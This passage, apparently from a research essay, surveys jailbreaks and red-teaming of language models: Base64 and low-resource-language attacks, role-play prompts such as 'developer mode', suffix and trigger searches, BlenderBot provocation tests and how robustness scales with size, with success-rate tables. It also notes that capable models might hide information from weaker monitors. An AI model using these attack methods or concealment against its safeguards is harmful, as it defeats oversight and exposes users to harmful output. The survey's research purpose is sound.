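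This rules out relying on a weak filter. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request or an answer written in it, for the same reason that a spam filter missed a misspelled word. Human reviewers may struggle with encoded text too. A more capable model might also hide information inside text that looks ordinary, and a less capable monitor would be unlikely to detect it. Wei's team therefore expects that protecting future models will require other models of similar ability.

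Parity in ability may still not be enough. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) presents theory and experiments on AI agents in which the relationship between a task and a safe way of doing it is more complex than the relationship between the task and any way of doing it. An agent can then learn to do unfamiliar tasks without learning to do them safely, and training on more tasks of the same kind may not fix this. The gpt-oss-20b result also came from a model trained to reason about safety before answering, which lets it apply all of its understanding to the decision.

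Another way to get parity between languages is to use the model's own internal representation of a request, which avoids having to train a separate filter on low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on their models' internal activations in the best-represented languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier labeled a request harmful, the system strengthened the harmfulness signal in the model's activations; otherwise, it removed the signal. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5, without any change to the models' weights.

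## Whether small or older models show the same failures

Wei and colleagues sent their 32 curated prompts to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, resisted Base64 jailbreaks but remained open to attacks in plain English. This result would be expected if Base64 jailbreaks depend on a model's ability to read Base64.

| Method | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Success on GPT-4 |
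|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 3% |
| AIM, a role-play prompt | 97% | 75% |
| "Developer mode" role play with a rant | 97% | 50% |
| Ban on long words | 69% | 22% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 3% | 34% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the Base64 prompts were unclear 91% of the time. It complied with one prompt and refused only two, so its main protection was that it couldn't read the requests. The combined attacks that worked best on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but at least one attack succeeded on each of the 32 prompts.

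Wei and colleagues attribute these differences to scale, but the two models also had different safety training. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. Better training may explain why role play worked less well on GPT-4, but it can't explain why Base64 attacks succeeded more often, since it should have had the opposite effect.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is far more capable than GPT-2. It can follow the long instructions in a role-play prompt, so we can't infer from its failures whether a model from 2019 could have failed the same way. Older chatbots and smaller models provide more direct evidence.

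### Chatbots trained to avoid offence

In August 2019, the month the GPT-2 trigger appeared, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook published *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They trained BERT to label messages as safe or offensive, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that this detector would label safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. After every round, the team collected 1,000 messages that had fooled the detector and retrained it on most of them.

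Workers averaged 4.56 points against the original detector but 1.6 in the third round. When the team then had them continue a conversation instead of writing a single message, the average rose to 2.89. A remark that is harmless by itself can be cruel as a reply, and the detector had been trained only on single messages.

The detector's failure shows that, three years before ChatGPT, training a system against known attacks could leave it open to a new kind. This was not mismatched generalization, because the detector failed to recognize the abuse.

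In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested the chatbots themselves. They list the retrained detector at 218 million parameters, while their main chatbot, a version of BlenderBot, had 2.7 billion. Its developers had trained it first on Reddit conversations, then on carefully chosen ones. In friendly conversations, an automated detector flagged 8.1% of replies before the second stage and 1.8% after it. The second stage didn't help when people tried to provoke the chatbot. Human judges rated 55.0% of its replies safe, compared with 57.2% for the model trained only on Reddit.

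The team then taught BlenderBot to change the subject. They ran a detector over its training conversations, and wherever it flagged the last message or the expected reply, they replaced the reply with an offer to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding. They used these examples to train the existing model further and to train a new one from scratch. For comparison, they also added a separate detector to an unchanged BlenderBot to change the subject for it.

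| System | Replies flagged in Reddit conversations | Replies judged safe under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.0% | 59.4% |
| BlenderBot | 10.0% | 55.0% |
| BlenderBot, further trained to change the subject | 0.9% | 75.6% |
| BlenderBot, trained from the start to change the subject | 0.1% | 68.3% |
| BlenderBot with a separate detector | Not reported | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot with a detector trained on attacks | Not reported | 94.4% |

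The model trained from the start changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to the Reddit conversations, yet almost a third of its replies under attack were unsafe. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because an automated detector produced one and people produced the other. The detector was also trained on much the same data as the detector used to prepare the training examples, which probably made the retrained models look safer than they were.

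The attack test reused 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke one of six chatbots. Most systems therefore faced attacks aimed at a different system, and a live attacker could probably do better. While collecting the conversations, Xu and colleagues found that the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message, as workers learned a particular chatbot's weaknesses. Workers often tried obvious abuse first, which existing detectors caught easily. The team got more unsafe replies by advising workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects.

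Two of these models had learned in training to change the subject, a simple form of refusal, and people still got unsafe replies from them by writing ordinary English. This is not quite a jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' sense, because the team did not check whether the chatbots would have refused a plainer version of each message. The unsafe replies were also mostly offensive remarks, which gave the user no dangerous knowledge.

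Some of the original BlenderBot's failures resemble competing objectives. When a user called old people gross, it agreed, and when another described stealing things in a park, it replied that this sounded like fun. Xu's team warned that a chatbot's tendency to agree would cause trouble when users were hostile. But they did not conclude that a pleasant chatbot had to be unsafe, since people in their tests found the further-trained model about as engaging as the original.

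### Resistance to attack and model size

These chatbots were small by the standards of 2022, so their weaknesses might have disappeared as models grew. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and others at Anthropic, tested this with 38,961 human-written attacks on models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew. Size made little difference for plain language models or for models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. It also made little difference for models using rejection sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the best-scoring ones.

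Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, call the relationship in Ganguli's results weak and point out that three sizes are too few to establish a clear trend. They tested a much wider range, with Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained each model to classify text, without any safety training, and attacked it with Zou and colleagues' suffix search, using a new ten-token suffix for every text.

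Larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack almost always fooled the smallest Pythia model but fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a task that asked which of two words was longer, size gave no advantage.

The team also tested Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training, on harmful questions. In these models, resistance to suffixes rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example. When they trained classifiers on attacks, the larger ones likewise needed fewer examples to become robust, though more computation. But at every size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for this training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its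 own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the team suggests that defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

Very small models were useful for some of these experiments but not others. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of ordinary spam-test messages correctly, so researchers could measure an attack's effect on it. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, only those with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the harmful questions before any attack. The smallest, with half a billion, refused 55.6%. An answer under attack is not evidence that the attack overcame a refusal if the model often answers the same question when asked directly, so Howe's team counted only questions that the model had refused beforehand.

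### Jailbreaks of small chat models

Modern training can produce much smaller models that refuse most harmful requests. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 chat models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions. They used 12 methods. One was to ask the question unchanged, and another was to find suffixes with the trigger search that Wallace's team had developed for models like GPT-2. An automated classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows four small models and a larger one that the team included for comparison.

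| Model | Question alone | Hand-written jailbreaks | Trigger search from 2019 | Suffix search from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 47.1% | 27.4% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 12.9% | 5.1% | 35.7% | 34.3% |
| MobiLlama, 500 million | 52.9% | 2.3% | 47.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2, 500 million | 10.0% | 20.0% | 34.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.0% | 21.1% | 25.7% | 67.1% |

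The Gemma model is smaller than the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on which Wallace's team tested their trigger. It gave harmful answers to only about 9 of the 70 questions, and the 2019 search raised this to about 25. A method and a model size that were both available in 2019 can therefore be enough for a jailbreak.

Hand-written jailbreaks, by contrast, made Gemma less likely to give a harmful answer than the question alone did, and two automated attacks built around elaborate templates never succeeded. On MobiLlama, hand-written jailbreaks cut the rate of harmful answers from 52.9% to 2.3%. The researchers attribute such results to the models' difficulty in following complicated prompts, and the low success rates mostly reflect this difficulty rather than safety. When the researchers used another model to check whether replies addressed the original question, those from the model families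 that seemed most resistant to complex attacks often did not.

Across all 59 models, size had almost no relationship with the attacks' average success rate (a rank correlation of +0.11, where +1 would mean that success always rose with size). But larger models were significantly more vulnerable to the two template-based attacks, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. One of these attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time against the SmolLM2 model with about 360 million parameters and 61.4% of the time against the 1.7 billion parameter version. Wei and colleagues reported the same pattern in much larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

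Training often mattered more than size. One version of MiniCPM, with about 2 billion parameters, was trained on example answers and gave harmful answers to 18.6% of direct questions. The rate was 45.7% for a version of the same size with additional training on preferences between answers. Models trained on more text tended to do better on direct questions, but not against the more advanced attacks.

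Howe's team found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted suffixes better, but in Wang's tests the suffix search succeeded about as often on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (55.7%) as on one six times its size (54.3%). The studies used different questions and judges, and Howe's team excluded questions that the model had not refused beforehand. That exclusion could matter a lot for small models.

Requests in low-resource languages almost never worked on small models, mainly because the models couldn't understand them. Many of the answers from successful jailbreaks were useless. One TinyLlama model, asked how to hurt people, kept repeating a generic phrase. The weaker model families often gave repetitive answers, while the two larger models in the study rarely did.

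### An experiment possible in late 2019

In September 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 triggers appeared, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which describes a way to train GPT-2 on such preferences. They trained a reward model on human choices among four possible outputs, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as InstructGPT's developers later did.

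A laboratory could have combined the two papers' methods by asking people to choose outputs in which GPT-2 declined to continue abusive text, training the model on those choices, and confirming that it usually declined. It could then have repeated the trigger search to find a string that made the model continue abusive text again. Testing the string on new text would have shown whether the attack was universal, and testing it on other sizes of GPT-2 would have shown whether it transferred.

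This experiment could also have tested the text-prediction side of competing objectives. GPT-2 could not reliably follow an instruction to begin its reply in a certain way, but the researchers could have written the opening themselves and let the model continue. If a few abusive words had been enough to override the training, the researchers would have found the weakness that Qi and colleagues later measured in Llama-2.

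Varying the penalty coefficient β would have been another test. By the odds formula, a refusal should become harder to overcome as β falls. With a reward margin Δr of 5, training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 12 when β is 2 and about 148 when β is 1. Lowering β also lets the model move further from its original behaviour. The later paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If that held for GPT-2, halving β would double the gain in reward at the optimum but quadruple the divergence.

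Researchers would have learned less about mismatched generalization from the experiment. They could have trained GPT-2 to avoid abuse about some subjects and tested it on others, or changed the spelling and style of the prompts. But they could not have tested whether it answered encoded requests, because it could not read and follow them. They also could not have measured how much dangerous help a jailbreak would provide, because GPT-2 could provide little.

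It might also have been difficult to make GPT-2 refuse consistently. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, below the size at which Howe's team saw Qwen2.5 models refuse more than 90% of harmful questions. A smaller model can refuse most of them, as Gemma does, but modern small models have advantages GPT-2 did not. Developers often train them on far more text than older guidelines recommend for their size, and use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. In 2019 there was no chat model for GPT-2 to learn from. A laboratory would have had a better chance of training it to do a narrow task, such as declining to continue insults.

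Later studies ran parts of this experiment. Xu's team taught a larger chatbot to deflect abuse by training it on rewritten replies, and had people attack it. They used neither reinforcement learning nor a gradient search. Wang's team ran the trigger search on small models that refused harmful requests, but did not control how developers had trained those models. Neither study varied the KL penalty to see how it affected resistance.

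### What each failure requires

Whether someone could have found a failure in an older model depends on what the model needs in order to fail that way.

| Failure | Trained refusal | Instruction following | Ability on unusual inputs | Harmful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 writes abuse after a trigger | No | No | No | No |
| Tay repeats abuse on command | No | One command | No | No |
| A model continues a harmful opening supplied by the attacker | Yes | No | No | Only for a useful answer |
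| A machine-found suffix gets past a refusal | Yes | Enough to answer a question | No | Only for a useful answer |
| A user prescribes an opening or bans refusals | Yes | Yes | No | Only for a useful answer |
| A user sets up elaborate role play | Yes | Yes, over long prompts | No | Only for a useful answer |
| A user writes in Base64 or a low-resource language | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for a useful answer |

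Even a model with no harmful knowledge can stop refusing and write a useless answer, as TinyLlama did. Researchers can study how that happens without putting anyone at risk.

The other requirements limit what researchers can learn from small or older models. A GPT-2 trained to refuse could have failed when given an opening to continue, and probably when given a string found by automated search. It could not have shown how people would use instructions to get past refusals, as they did in the first ChatGPT jailbreaks. Researchers needed a model that followed instructions across a wide range of tasks to see that.

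### The risk of false reassurance

The best argument for studying jailbreaks in capable models is that results from weaker ones can be misleading. Someone who tested only small models would have seen that translating a request into a low-resource language almost never worked, and might have dismissed the risk. Base64 encoding would have looked equally harmless on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is also hard to extrapolate from small models without safety training, because Howe and colleagues found that the effect of size varied by task.

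Researchers could have avoided part of this mistake by separating refusals from confused replies. A refusal is evidence that safety training covers the input, while a confused reply means only that the attack has not been properly tested and may work once a model can read the input. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13 but suggested that GPT-5 might. Such forecasts work only for abilities that someone has thought of, and Wei and colleagues also warned that new abilities can appear unpredictably.

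Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives, the conflict between following instructions and refusing, come from the training objective. If they are right, there is less reason to wait for more capable models before studying this failure. They report that the same principles of attack worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, though the prompts needed changes. The conflict still required a model that could both follow instructions and refuse. But in 2020, BlenderBot had already learned to deflect abuse in most conversations and still produced it when provoked.

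### Whether the precursors are chosen with hindsight

Anyone who knows how ChatGPT failed can search the earlier literature for similar-looking failures and ignore the rest. Howe and colleagues list attacks on speech recognition, image captioning and game-playing systems, few of which anyone would now call early jailbreaks. With so many failures to choose from, some would resemble jailbreaks by chance.

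This objection is weaker where researchers made the connection before ChatGPT. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues attributed Tay's failure to adversarial attacks and discussed it alongside attacks on Google's toxicity detector. A year later, in one paragraph, Xu and colleagues discussed Tay, the GPT-2 triggers and the limits of training on clean text. They concluded that any public chatbot had to withstand deliberate attacks, and they built a test for this. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Bai and colleagues listed "competing objectives" among the topics they had analysed in training a helpful and harmless assistant.

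Someone reading this work in 2020 could have predicted that safety training would improve a chatbot's ordinary behaviour more than its behaviour under attack. They might also have expected a separate detector to protect users better than training the model alone, as it did in Xu's tests. They would have been much less likely to predict jailbreaks written in Base64, or a chatbot that refused to give dangerous instructions in English but gave them in Zulu. Xu's team worried mainly about offensive language, and to a lesser extent about unsound medical advice, rather than about correct answers to dangerous questions.
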